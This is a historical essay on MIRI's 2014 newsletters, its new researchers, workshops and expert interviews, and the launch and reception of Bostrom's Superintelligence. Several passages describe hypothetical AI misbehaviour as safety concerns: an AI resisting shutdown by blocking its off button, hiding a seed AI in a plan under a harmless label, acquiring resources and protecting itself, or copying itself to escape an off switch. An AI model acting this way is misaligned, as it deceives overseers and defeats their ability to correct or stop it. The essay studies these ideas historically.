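# MIRI's monthly newsletter in 2014, the year of Superintelligence

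## MIRI and its newsletter at the start of 2014

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people. In 2014 it sent its supporters a short newsletter almost every month, signed by its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser. The issues announced new staff, papers, interviews and fundraisers, and passed on news from friendly organisations. That same year, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which brought MIRI's subject to a wide public.

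MIRI and Bostrom used "superintelligence" to mean an intellect much better than the best human minds in practically every field. MIRI expected that someone would eventually build one, and feared that it could do enormous harm without any malice. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), which MIRI sent out under its old name, describes how advanced AI might displace human civilisation simply by using up resources that people need to survive. "Friendly AI" was MIRI's term for advanced AI whose goals are good for humans. MIRI (2013) described it as an AI with humane values that improves itself stably. Stability matters because a system able to rewrite its own program could lose its good values in the process. Researchers later switched to the term "aligned AI".

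### From movement-building to mathematics

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and writer, founded MIRI in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its stated purpose then was to create a Friendly AI itself, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki chronology. Over the next three years, Yudkowsky came to think that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality.

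Until 2004 the institute was in effect Yudkowsky working alone. By 2006 most of its effort went into outreach, as Muehlhauser recounts in the research part of MIRI's *2013 in Review*. It ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and the discussion site LessWrong. Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences, a long series of essays on clear thinking, and then a fan fiction story, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. Muehlhauser used to ask new donors and researchers how they had first come across MIRI, and by the end of 2013 the Harry Potter story was the most common answer.

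Muehlhauser joined as an intern in April 2011 and became executive director that November. He built MIRI's first comprehensive donor database, tightened its accounting and started the newsletter. In December 2012 the institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, a separate organisation, and set most of the proceeds aside for a future Friendly AI team. The institute's rationality training had already moved to a new body, the Center for Applied Rationality. In that December's newsletter, Muehlhauser summed up twelve years of movement-building as "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research." The sale required the institute to change its name, and it became MIRI on 30 January 2013.

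MIRI gave its reasons in a strategy post in April 2013. It doubted that more outreach would achieve much, and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge had begun doing outreach with a prestige that MIRI could not match. MIRI also decided to write fewer explanatory papers, partly because Bostrom's forthcoming book would serve the same purpose. Strategic research, the study of how AI might develop and what could be done about it now, still seemed valuable. But few people were able to do it, and newcomers struggled to catch up because nobody had written down most of the existing analysis.

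That left the technical side of Friendly AI, which MIRI divided into philosophy problems and mathematics problems. The philosophy problems, such as how to extrapolate human values, were so confusing that nobody could yet state them precisely. Mathematicians could already work on the mathematics problems, such as how a self-modifying system could trust the reasoning of its successors. MIRI chose the mathematics. A mathematician could take an interest in such a problem without first accepting MIRI's views about the future. In an encouraging early sign, Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, had commented on a draft result within hours of its appearing on MIRI's blog.

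MIRI preferred testing people and problems at workshops to hiring quickly, and it expected each workshop to cost about $5,000. It held five in 2013, attended by 35 different researchers. Nearly all were under 30, and only three held faculty posts at assistant professor level or above. At the end of the year, it seemed to Muehlhauser that MIRI had produced about as much public Friendly AI research in 2013 as in all the years before. The earlier output was small, consisting of a few non-technical works, some philosophical writing on decision theory and three somewhat technical papers. Muehlhauser added that Yudkowsky alone had made far more progress in those earlier years than the 2013 workshops did, though most of it was unpublished.

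At the end of 2013 MIRI had five full-time employees. Four worked on management and operations, and Yudkowsky was the only researcher, although MIRI had declared itself a mathematics institute. Muehlhauser defended the ratio by arguing that good administrators were easier to find than Friendly AI researchers, and that every hour a researcher spent on grant proposals or event planning was wasted. In its review of 2014, MIRI also counted one full-time technical researcher at the start of the year. New researchers joined in the spring.

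### The newsletter

The first monthly newsletter was the July 2012 issue. MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013) mentions the launch among the past year's improvements and explains that it was meant to improve public communication. The readership was modest and grew slowly. In the outreach part of MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Muehlhauser reported 9,152 subscribers in January 2013 and 10,024 on 22 December.

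The early issues were long and chatty. Each opened with a personal letter, "Greetings from the Executive Director", followed by illustrated articles with headings. The December 2012 issue had twelve of these articles, including a summary of a paper on AI predictions, short biographies of four new research associates and a profile of a volunteer who had transcribed conference talks. Departing staff got a written appreciation. In *MIRI's September Newsletter* (2013), Muehlhauser said goodbye to the researcher Carl Shulman, printed excerpts from three interviews with experts and introduced a student who was translating MIRI's articles into Spanish.

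By February 2014 nearly all of that had gone. Issues now had three headings (Research Updates, News Updates and Other Updates) with a few linked lines under each, followed by the same closing sentence inviting questions. In the issue of 18 March, Muehlhauser (2014) skipped the greeting, began with the news of four new researchers and the date of the next workshop, and listed nine expert interviews by name and subject only. Other Updates carried news from outside MIRI. In *December newsletter*, for example, Muehlhauser (2014) passed on the Center for Effective Altruism's offer of $1,000 to anyone who introduced it to a person it went on to hire. During a fundraiser, an appeal for donations could come before everything else. The shorter form suited an organisation that had decided to spend less time on outreach, and an issue took only a minute or two to read. But it left out the director's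 monthly account of his thinking, which would have been useful to historians as the year became more interesting.

Eleven issues bear 2014 dates:

- 17 February
- 18 March
- 10 April
- the first day of each month from May to December

MIRI probably didn't publish a newsletter in January 2014. Its blog has none from the turn of the year or from late January. An issue in the middle of the month is possible but unlikely.

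### The February issue

The 17 February issue still began with "Dear friends" and a single sentence introducing news about an ebook, research, job openings and "Google's new AI ethics board".

The ebook was *Smarter Than Us*, a short introduction to the risks of machine intelligence by Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at FHI. MIRI had commissioned it and released it on the same day as the newsletter (MIRI, 2014). Armstrong had written it in late 2012, but for more than a year MIRI had no staff time to turn the text into an ebook. Muehlhauser counted it as an exception to the plan to scale back direct outreach further in 2014. Sales of all MIRI's ebooks brought in about $7,000 that year.

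Some copies of the 2014 issues are missing the lists of links under their headings. In the February issue, the links are missing under both Research Updates and News Updates, and only part of the content can be recovered from MIRI's blog. The research list began with two analyses. *Robust Cooperation: A Case Study in Friendly AI Research* discussed what could be learned from a recent paper on the prisoner's dilemma, the standard puzzle about two players who each gain by betraying the other. *How Big is the Field of Artificial Intelligence?* tried to measure the field's size, then and in the past, to help with forecasting. The job openings were on a new careers page, where MIRI (2014) sought mathematicians to work on Friendly AI theory but asked candidates not to apply directly as their next step. MIRI had been finding people through workshops. Of 227 serious workshop applicants in 2013, it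 had judged 60 promising so far, and 23 of those attended a workshop that year.

The Other Updates section is intact, and most of it concerns Google. In January the company had bought DeepMind, a London AI firm, for about $400 million by Muehlhauser's figure, and had reportedly agreed to set up a board to oversee the ethics of its AI work. Muehlhauser treats the board as a fact in his opening sentence but calls it "rumored" in the item itself. He could have been firmer there, because the technology news site The Information had broken the story and Bosker (2014), in *Google's New A.I. Ethics Board Might Save Humanity From Extinction*, wrote on 29 January that the Huffington Post had confirmed it. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute reported that Armstrong had welcomed the board as a positive step.

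Muehlhauser told MIRI's readers that Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, had written a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, took the risks of AI "quite seriously" and had published ideas on how to fund safe artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. He added that Legg was far from the only person at DeepMind who cared about safety. In *An Ethics Board Could Be Humanity's Salvation*, Bosker (2014) quoted a 2011 interview in which Legg said that human extinction would probably occur eventually and called AI the "number 1 risk for this century". Bosker remarked that this sounded more like a ranting survivalist than a prize-winning computer scientist. Muehlhauser thought it was good news that someone with such fears was helping to run a leading AI laboratory.

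The last item was Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, then available only for pre-order. Muehlhauser had already read it three times and called it excellent and "easily the most cohesive, comprehensive coverage of the subject so far". His praise seems sincere, but he was hardly a neutral reviewer. He and Bostrom had just published a paper together, *Why We Need Friendly AI*. Since 2013, MIRI had planned its research on the assumption that the book would explain the problem to outsiders, and expected to help promote it.

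### Reading the newsletters as evidence

The newsletters are good evidence of what MIRI told its supporters and when. The February issue shows that MIRI was recommending Bostrom's book by then, and it records a first reaction to the DeepMind purchase, unrevised in light of later events. The newsletters are much weaker evidence of how well the work was going. In the April 2013 issue, Muehlhauser wrote that it was exciting to see mathematics win academic attention so quickly, and cited Gowers's comment. In a much more sober review at the end of the year, he wrote that the workshops had led to less independent research than he had hoped, and that the leading researchers he approached complained most often that MIRI's work was not formal enough or not clear enough to follow.

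Small facts need checking too, since the same April issue put attendance at MIRI's relaunch party at about 50, while the year-end review put it at about 65. The web copies also sometimes differ from what subscribers received. The greeting in the archived July 2012 issue is to friends of the "Machine Intelligence Research Institute", a name the organisation took six months later, so somebody must have changed the text afterwards. A copy of the December 2012 issue that a subscriber forwarded to several mailing lists still has "Singularity Institute" throughout.

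### Later years

Muehlhauser still signed the *February 2015 Newsletter* (2015), which reported Elon Musk's $10 million gift for AI safety research. Nate Soares succeeded him as executive director that year, and by November Rob Bensinger was compiling the issues in much the same short form. Publication stopped after July 2022. When it resumed, *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter* (Harlan, 2024) announced that MIRI's top priority was now public communication and policy change, because it had grown more pessimistic about solving the technical problem in time. MIRI had given up outreach in 2013 and was now returning to it with a far more urgent message. In issue 126, MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), sent on 30 June, Bensinger and Alana Horowitz Friedman introduced AI StopWatch, a channel where MIRI's writers comment on AI news daily, and asked readers to press their political representatives for an international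 halt to frontier AI development.

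## January to June: new researchers, one workshop and the expert interviews

On 13 January 2014 MIRI published an edited transcript of an argument about whether its strategy made sense. The previous October, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser had met three members of the effective altruism community, which tries to work out how to do the most good (MIRI, 2014). Holden Karnofsky was co-CEO of GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Jacob Steinhardt was a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there. In the 62-page transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Karnofsky began by admitting that he, Steinhardt and Amodei often complained to each other about MIRI's strategy without really knowing what MIRI was doing or why.

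### Does safety have to come first?

Yudkowsky believed that a project would have to design its AI for safety from the ground up. He had never had much hope of handing safety results to a project that was about to finish something dangerous. Steinhardt thought that the more technical research people did on safety, the later a developer could add it. Amodei pointed out that engineers didn't build vision systems with safety in mind, and asked whether that would make such a system too dangerous to use in a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky said it wouldn't, if the system was a well-understood statistical algorithm that only formed beliefs. He worried about the parts that chose actions, and above all about the part that rewrote the AI's own code, because a single error there could permanently change the AI's goals.

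Steinhardt asked why statistical testing couldn't give enough assurance. Yudkowsky replied that he trusted a statistical guarantee for exactly what it covered. A thousand successful trials are strong evidence about the next one if conditions stay the same, but a system that becomes superintelligent is no longer in the conditions in which its makers tested it. He gave the example of an AI that makes people happy at first, when it can do so only by making them smile. Once it is powerful enough, it fills the universe with smiling faces. Steinhardt called this an extraordinarily dysfunctional AI, and Amodei thought it must have a very brittle model of the world. Yudkowsky answered that the AI had understood the difference between smiles and happiness all along, and that the programmers had misunderstood the AI.

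He then explained why he thought values were more fragile than beliefs. A system with a false belief makes wrong predictions, so the parts that still work can detect the mistake. If a tenth of its values are corrupted, no prediction fails, and the other nine tenths give the system no reason to correct the change. Steinhardt accepted that specifying values was a real problem but expected developers to have strong incentives to solve it before AI became superhuman. Yudkowsky asked who was working on it. Steinhardt didn't know of anyone, but he then described programs that inferred drivers' goals from their driving.

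Yudkowsky's reply about the smiling faces is good, because a better model of the world wouldn't have helped. But he knew less than Steinhardt about where machine learning was going. He said neural networks were still around but had "lost", and Steinhardt had to tell him they were the hottest thing in the field. Most of the progress in AI over the next decade came from neural networks.

### Waiting for better tools

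Karnofsky agreed that Friendly AI was extremely hard, so he wanted to postpone much of the work. He thought researchers would do better experimenting on an advanced AI in a future laboratory than working on pure theory in 2013. He imagined a tool like Google Maps that proposed a plan and let people decide whether to follow it.

Yudkowsky doubted that people would understand the plans well enough to decide. Someone might ask for a facility to cure malaria and receive a design that contained the seed of another AI, under a harmless label such as "malaria curing efficiency modulator". Amodei replied that the operators could ask the AI what it predicted would happen if they built the facility, and reject the plan if they didn't like the answer. Yudkowsky thought the answers might be too long and alien to follow. He didn't rule out a question-answering system with no goals of its own, but guessed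 that it would take 50 years longer to develop than a Friendly AI, and feared that the world wouldn't have that long.

The two sides did find out what they disagreed about. Yudkowsky said that if Friendly AI proved much easier than he expected, it would be because an AI's internal workings were easier to make transparent than he thought. Amodei called this the linchpin of the debate. This was useful to identify because researchers could test it by trying to understand the systems they had.

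### Which people should do the work?

Karnofsky also thought that Friendly AI was too big a problem for Yudkowsky and a team he had trained himself. Karnofsky wanted it to become an academic field like string theory, and he wanted MIRI to talk less to whichever academics would listen and more to people who worked on AI. Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the problem.

Yudkowsky had little faith in academics here. He said people who proposed designs for Friendly AI didn't then attack their own ideas, as any computer security expert would. Karnofsky thought scientists criticised themselves routinely, and would do so in this field once they took it seriously. Amodei objected that the reasoning was circular, because all of Yudkowsky's examples came from Friendly AI, a field that barely existed. Yudkowsky never really answered this, saying only that he trusted his observation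 more than any theory that explained it.

Muehlhauser found the dispute confusing, since he saw engaging academics as a significant part of his job. He suggested that they really disagreed about which academics to approach and how much of the work to do in public, because someone could use knowledge about Friendly AI to build an unfriendly AI.

They also disagreed about how to present the problems. Amodei thought a clear description in English would be enough, because academics could work out the mathematics. Yudkowsky felt that he had to do between 50 and 80 percent of the work on a problem before anyone else could take it up. This explains MIRI's attention to the Löbian obstacle, a difficulty in formal logic that hinders a system from trusting a successor that reasons as it does. Yudkowsky didn't think the obstacle was very important for AI, and it might never arise in a real system. He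 valued it because it was precise enough for other people to work on. Steinhardt had heard him say this several times and still thought he meant that the obstacle was real but minor.

Near the end, Yudkowsky offered another open problem, which was to design an AI that pursues a goal but has no incentive to stop people from shutting it down. Steinhardt suggested a program that halts on a certain input. Yudkowsky replied that an AI with a goal could still put its hand in front of the button. Steinhardt came to agree that the problem was important, but thought researchers would have to solve several others first. Later in the year, MIRI released a paper on the problem, which it called corrigibility.

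In a second conversation published by MIRI (2014), held on 21 January, Steinhardt told Muehlhauser that differences in culture and communication might be a bigger obstacle for MIRI than the length of its arguments. He would have started with badly engineered software and the growing reliance on autonomous systems. Muehlhauser had already drafted something similar, but some people weren't excited about it.

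MIRI kept its mathematical approach but moved towards the critics on one point. In MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), Muehlhauser reported hearing that AI researchers had begun to ask what they and their students could do, and he promised them an overview of the technical agenda. MIRI also deserves credit for publishing these criticisms. Its summer fundraising appeal (MIRI, 2014) even listed four transcribed strategy conversations among its recent accomplishments.

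### Four new researchers

MIRI announced its new staff in March, at a party in Berkeley with more than 100 guests. Muehlhauser (2014) introduced Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares as full-time Friendly AI researchers and told long-standing supporters to note the date: "March 2014, MIRI starts building its Friendly AI team." Neither researcher was at the party. Fallenstein was still in Britain and Soares in Seattle, and they started work in April.

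Both had come through the workshops. Fallenstein had attended four and contributed to several new results. Soares had studied much of MIRI's recommended course list before the December 2013 workshop, where he impressed the staff with both his mathematics and his writing. The other two recruits were part-time. Rob Bensinger worked with Yudkowsky on descriptions of open problems, and Katja Grace, who had already written a study for MIRI on progress in algorithms, researched forecasting.

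MIRI had discouraged direct applications in February, but *MIRI's April 2014 Newsletter* (Muehlhauser, 2014) advertised for a mathematics researcher, a science writer and an executive assistant, and offered help with visas. MIRI later said it had also made its offer to researchers more competitive. Even so, the next full-time researcher, Patrick LaVictoire, another regular at the workshops, didn't arrive until March 2015.

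### The May workshop

The year's only workshop ran from 3 to 11 May. MIRI (2014) gave its subjects as decision theory, which studies how an agent should choose, and tiling agents, MIRI's model of an agent that builds successors and must be able to trust their reasoning. Nine people took part:

- Mihály Barasz, Marcello Herreshoff and Nate Soares, all listed under Google
- Paul Christiano and Qiaochu Yuan of UC Berkeley
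- Benja Fallenstein of Bristol University
- Patrick LaVictoire of the University of Wisconsin
- Nisan Stiennon of Stanford
- Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI

All of them had attended a workshop before. In March, Muehlhauser described the restriction as an experiment, one of several formats that MIRI wanted to try that year. If nobody needed an introduction, the group could begin with the hardest questions. By June he had a firmer reason. The 2013 workshops had produced results and led to two hires, but newcomers had found it difficult to contribute because they needed better tutorials and more time to think about the problems than a week in Berkeley gave them.

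At that point MIRI still expected to hold more workshops for veterans, but it held none. In its review of the year, MIRI said it wanted to give its researchers time to write up existing results and to concentrate on recruiting. Money is unlikely to have been the main problem, since workshops were cheap. Workshops had supplied both new researchers, but more workshops would also have brought in more newcomers who couldn't follow the research, and MIRI had yet to write the material that would help them. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists six introductory meetings between May and August of the following year, after the agenda was published. Each lasted three days and covered one topic from the agenda.

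### MIRIx and the research guide

MIRI also looked for researchers outside Berkeley through its MIRIx programme, which paid for workshops that mathematicians and computer scientists organised locally to study MIRI's research problems. In the summer appeal, MIRI said it was expanding the programme "largely to grow the pool of people we can plausibly hire". A student could start by reading papers with a local group, and MIRI could later invite the most promising members to a workshop, pay them for part-time research or offer them a job.

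The programme had 8 groups in July, 10 in August, 13 in December and 14 by March 2015, by which time about 85 people had attended at least one session. This is a respectable start, but attending a session didn't require much. *MIRIxUW workshop report* (Eisenstat, 2015) describes a meeting in February 2015 at which four people discussed three readings, including papers by Fallenstein and Christiano. By contrast, the Future of Humanity Institute hosted a MIRIx workshop on the technical agenda for AI safety, and listed among those present Bostrom, Christiano and Grace, who already knew the subject.

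Sam Eisenstat, who organised the four-person meeting, went on to do more or less what MIRI had hoped. He attended the first introductory workshop in May 2015, while working at Twitter, and was on MIRI's staff list in November 2017. His case suggests how long the process could take, but one case can't show how well the programme worked, and he might have joined MIRI without it.

*A Guide to MIRI's Research*, also published in 2014, helped students who had no group nearby by listing the topics and papers to study for each area of the agenda. Soares had already shown that a capable person could prepare alone from a reading list, so the guide was a sensible and inexpensive project. MIRI supplemented it with visits of a few days or weeks by researchers who already knew the problems, and helped pay for SPARC, a summer camp for mathematically gifted teenagers. Muehlhauser had other ideas in June,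 such as cash prizes, advertisements in mathematics journals and a tour of tutorials in many cities. At the end of the year he judged that the research programme had grown less than he wanted, mostly because MIRI lacked the staff to start new recruitment projects.

### The expert interviews

The newsletters of early 2014 carried many interviews, mostly written exchanges between Muehlhauser and an outside specialist, which MIRI published on its blog. MIRI released 54 interviews in 2014, most of them in the first half of the year. In March alone, Muehlhauser (2014) listed conversations on space colonisation, research tactics, voting and other forms of social choice, and America's readiness for biological threats. Other interviewees included the physicist Max Tegmark, the logician Anil Nerode and the brain-implant engineer Randal Koene.

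Muehlhauser used many of the interviews to learn from people who write software for trains and aircraft and prove that, under certain conditions, it won't cause a crash. He told the guests at the March party that he was immersing himself in this work, which he called "AI safety engineering". He also wanted to find people in the field who might take an interest in the long-term safety of AI. His interviewees included Johann Schumann, who worked on air traffic control software at NASA's Ames Research Center (MIRI, *Johann Schumann on high-assurance systems*, 2014), and Michael Fisher, the director of a centre for autonomous systems at Liverpool (MIRI, *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, 2014).

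Gerwin Klein led research on formal methods at NICTA, Australia's national centre for computing research. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. Klein's team had done this for seL4, a microkernel, the core of an operating system reduced to its essentials. They had chosen a design they could verify, and kept the proof up to date for almost a decade as the requirements and the code changed. Klein told MIRI that seL4 was very small compared with Linux, which had a few million lines of code. He thought truly autonomous systems were a long way off. If someone built a system whose behaviour was truly unexpected, he didn't believe anyone could make it safe.

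This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to verify a superintelligence, which would presumably do many things its makers hadn't foreseen. Yudkowsky had suggested in October that researchers might get around the problem by proving that a system reasons correctly and improves itself safely, without predicting every situation it will meet. Nobody knew how to do that for a system that learned from experience.

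Daniel Roy, a statistician at the University of Toronto, explained a limit on such reasoning. He and two colleagues had studied conditional probability, the chance of one thing given that another is true. Roy wanted to know whether a single algorithm could take any program that generates random pairs of numbers, X and Y, and work out the probabilities for Y given the value of X. If X can take only finitely many values, such an algorithm exists, though it is inefficient. If X can be any number between 0 and 1, no algorithm works in every case. The proof depends on the halting problem, the impossibility of writing a program that can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. The difficult cases are unusual, and Roy's paper gives conditions under which general methods exist. The result was relevant to MIRI, which also studied what ideal reasoners could and couldn't do.

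John Fox had worked on AI in medicine since the 1970s. His interview appeared on 4 September, and Brent (2014) forwarded it to a mailing list, commenting that AI came "well below natural stupidity" on his own list of existential threats. Fox was more worried. In the early 1990s he had set up a project to design AI systems that doctors could trust with decisions. He had assumed that AI companies would accept a duty of care like that of drug manufacturers, but he now called this naive. The companies put winning customers first, and he expected governments would have to regulate them.

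Fox thought existing methods could probably make simple hospital robots safe. But he saw no convincing reason to believe those methods would be enough for AI with general intelligence, because such a system would have to handle dangers its designers couldn't anticipate. A guarantee of safety might be impossible even in principle, and researchers hadn't yet defined "safe" in computational terms.

### Did the engineers have better intuitions?

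In the March talk, Muehlhauser claimed that safety engineers had much better intuitions about AI safety than most AI researchers. He said he hadn't met a safety engineer who expected fully autonomous systems to behave well by default. He thought they understood how hard it was to turn good behaviour into precise requirements, and knew that developers couldn't add safety at the end.

Klein and Fox broadly support him. Klein's kernel is a clear example of a system designed for proof from the beginning, and Fox was frank about how little anyone could guarantee. But Muehlhauser had sought out safety specialists, who were unlikely to think safety was easy. He also tended to suggest the answer in his questions. In MIRI's *Emil Vassev on Formal Verification* (January 2014), he described two "cultures", one that tries to make a system safe near the end of development and one that designs for safety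 from the ground up, and asked Vassev whether he saw them too. However, Fox remained surprised at how confident software developers were that the worst wouldn't happen, so building software for serious purposes evidently didn't give people good intuitions by itself.

Even if Muehlhauser was right about the engineers, their agreement couldn't settle his argument with Steinhardt. When Muehlhauser compared Friendly AI to a Mars rover in October, Steinhardt replied that the rover's designers could rely on a very restricted environment: "Space is really nice, because there's not that much stuff." Similarly, engineers can prove that two trains won't collide because they can describe the track. Their experience shows that high safety standards require early design decisions, but not that proof will still work for a machine acting in the whole world, which Klein and Fox both had doubts about.

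The interviews seem to have worked better for recruiting theorists than safety specialists. Nik Weaver, whom Muehlhauser interviewed about paradoxes of rational agency, was a visiting researcher at MIRI in 2014. The mathematician John Baez had attended the workshop of December 2013. Among the safety specialists, John Fox may have been the John Fox from Oxford who attended a workshop in August 2015. Muehlhauser acknowledged in March that almost none of the engineers were thinking about long-term issues yet. At least one, Kathleen Fisher, later turned to AI, though her interview with Muehlhauser may have had nothing to do with it. Fisher, who had run a programme on secure military software at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, discussed AI and formal verification in The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update* (2025).

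### The end of the interviews

Midway through 2014 MIRI gave the interviews a lower priority because each new one seemed to add less than the last. The decision also fitted the June plan, in which Muehlhauser said MIRI would finish a few pending pieces of strategic research and leave most such work to other organisations. MIRI had begun nearly all of the year's interviews by early 2014, so they kept appearing for months after he lost interest in starting more. The interviews with Roy and Fox came out in September.

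Muehlhauser left MIRI in 2015 and became a research analyst at GiveWell, Karnofsky's organisation. He later directed grants for AI governance at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell. Soares, his successor at MIRI, answered questions online in June 2015 under the name So8res. He expected the biggest change under his leadership to be "more engagement with the academic mainstream", though he thought Muehlhauser would probably have moved in the same direction.

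## May to December: three fundraisers and the publication of Superintelligence

MIRI cut back its outreach in 2013 partly because it expected Nick Bostrom's book to explain the problem to outsiders. *Superintelligence* came out in Britain on 3 July 2014 and in the United States on 1 September, and by the end of the year far more people were discussing the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI did little of that outreach itself, but it raised $1,237,557 during the year, more than 60 percent of it through three fundraising drives.

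### The argument of the book

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) argues that a machine as intelligent as a person would probably lead fairly quickly to a far more intelligent one, because it could help improve its own design. The improved machine might be powerful enough to take control of the world's resources. Chapter 7 makes two claims that explain why this would be dangerous, and KIT's *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* sets them out formally. The orthogonality thesis is that a mind of any ability could have almost any final goal, so intelligence wouldn't make the machine good. The instrumental convergence thesis is that almost any final goal would give the machine reasons to acquire resources and protect itself. A machine told to make paperclips might turn everything it could reach into paperclips. Asking for exactly one million wouldn't help, because the machine could use up everything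 else checking that it had counted correctly. People therefore need to give the first superintelligence suitable goals before it becomes too powerful to correct. Bostrom thinks this is very hard, because most goals a programmer could write down would have consequences that nobody wants.

### MIRI's part in the launch

In *MIRI's October Newsletter* (2013), Muehlhauser reported that MIRI's document production team was helping to prepare the book for publication. The following summer, MIRI told donors that it was also helping Bostrom promote the book in the United States.

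Muehlhauser had recommended the book warmly in February, but he announced its release very briefly. Muehlhauser (2014) put the announcement last in *MIRI's August 2014 newsletter*, below the news that MIRI now accepted stellars, a new digital currency. He told American readers that they could already buy the Kindle edition and gave the date of a talk by Bostrom at UC Berkeley.

The talk, on 12 September, was the last of seven American events. The tour dates published by FHI (2014) include Microsoft's research laboratory, Google's headquarters and a sold-out evening at Town Hall Seattle. MIRI hosted the Berkeley event and later described the audience as "a packed house" (MIRI, 2014).

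Three days later Katja Grace, MIRI's part-time forecasting researcher, began a reading group on LessWrong. According to MIRI's *Superintelligence reading group*, she posted a summary of about half a chapter, with notes and questions, each Monday at 6 pm Pacific time, and readers discussed it in the comments. People who hadn't read the book could still take part. The 29 weekly topics were enough to last until the end of March 2015, and MIRI planned to turn Grace's notes into a reading guide.

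Interest fell as the weeks went by. LessWrong's *reading group* page shows 233 comments on the first post, 139 on the third, 114 on the fifth and 50 on the post of late November. That decline is normal for a long course, and 50 comments is still a lively discussion. But the group met on a site MIRI maintained, so it probably did more to educate people who were already interested than to attract new ones.

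### Hawking and Musk

Some of the public attention came before the book. In an article for the *Independent* on 1 May, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the AI researcher Stuart Russell wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. They compared humanity to people who are told that a superior alien civilisation will arrive in a few decades and reply only that they will leave the lights on. They wrote that little serious research on the problem was taking place outside four non-profit institutes, including MIRI. Tegmark had an interest in this claim because he was a founder of another of the four, the Future of Life Institute (FLI).

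On 2 August, Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and wrote that AI was "Potentially more dangerous than nukes." The Christian Science Monitor article *Elon Musk* reported that Twitter users shared or liked the message thousands of times. The book was 17th on the *New York Times* list of bestselling science books for August.

On 24 October Musk answered questions at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014), he guessed that AI was humanity's "biggest existential threat" and suggested national or international regulation. He compared AI developers to a man in a story who is sure he can control the demon he has summoned. He was then so absorbed in the subject that he had to ask the next person to repeat her question.

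Muehlhauser wrote in *MIRI's November Newsletter* that Musk had been talking about the risk "quite a bit lately". Musk had also joined the external advisory boards of FLI and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), both of which worked closely with MIRI.

Hawking spoke out again on 2 December, when the BBC asked him about his new communication system. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* quotes him as saying that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", because it would redesign itself faster than people could evolve. Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot, told the BBC that he expected people to stay in charge of the technology for "a decently long time".

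The link to Bostrom is clear for Musk's message in August, although Musk had already told a television interviewer in June that AI might have a dangerous outcome. It is weaker for Hawking, whose May article traced the idea of a self-improving machine back to the mathematician Irving Good in 1965. The book probably did less to make people worry than to give those already worried a long, careful argument to point to. Many news readers never reached that argument. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) complains that most people probably learned only that Hawking found AI scary.

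In its review of the year, MIRI said public outreach about its main concerns had "massively increased" even as its own efforts declined. It gave most of the credit to Bostrom, Hawking, Musk, CSER and FLI. This seems fair, since MIRI's own contribution was one ebook, a few talks and media interviews, and help with someone else's book. The decision to leave outreach to more prestigious people worked better than MIRI could reasonably have expected.

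### The reviewers

In *Superintelligence review*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2014) called the book "terribly important". He translated his magazine review of it into English in the hope of starting a discussion, and planned a handful of further blog posts because he had much more to say.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, also admired the first three chapters, on the possible routes to superhuman intelligence, and called them the best survey of the material he had seen. But in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), he found serious flaws in most of the rest.

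Davis thought Bostrom was wrong to treat intelligence as a single quantity that could grow almost without limit. Bostrom expected a machine with human intelligence to become superintelligent if its makers made it bigger and faster. Davis answered that speed only saves time, since a machine that runs ten times slower can do the same work if its owner waits ten times as long. That is true, but time would matter a great deal if the machine were competing with people. Davis made a stronger argument when he questioned whether more intelligence always brings more power. Brains grew enormously before humans appeared, without giving any animal control of the planet. He suggested that a superintelligence might be to people as an elephant is to a mouse, more intelligent but not in control.

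Davis objected mainly that Bostrom made intelligence look easy and ethics look hard. An AI that could manipulate people would have to understand what they considered moral, and Davis couldn't see why it would then be difficult to make the AI follow that morality. He proposed choosing admirable dead people, whom the AI couldn't influence, and telling the AI to do nothing they would have seriously disapproved of.

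In his argument with Steinhardt and Amodei, Yudkowsky had already given the obvious reply that an AI can understand what people want without caring about it. In 2014, nobody knew how to give a machine an instruction like Davis's. Today's language models can usually follow one, so his proposal looks better now than MIRI would probably have predicted. But their developers still can't guarantee that a model will follow it in every situation, and Bostrom was worried about a machine that might cause a catastrophe by failing just once.

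Davis also wanted every robot to contain an off switch that it couldn't reach, perhaps one that set off a small grenade. This would be less useful against a program that could copy itself to other computers. If such precautions seemed inadequate, he didn't object to rules that would stop AI research far short of human intelligence, though he saw no need for them in the foreseeable future. MIRI now campaigns for similar rules. Davis thanked Muehlhauser for his feedback on the review, and MIRI later published a reply.

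The philosopher John Searle reviewed the book in the 9 October issue of The New York Review of Books. He argued that computers are not conscious and so have no real beliefs or desires. In his view, a conscious person could program robots to kill, but the robots could never decide to destroy humanity for reasons of their own.

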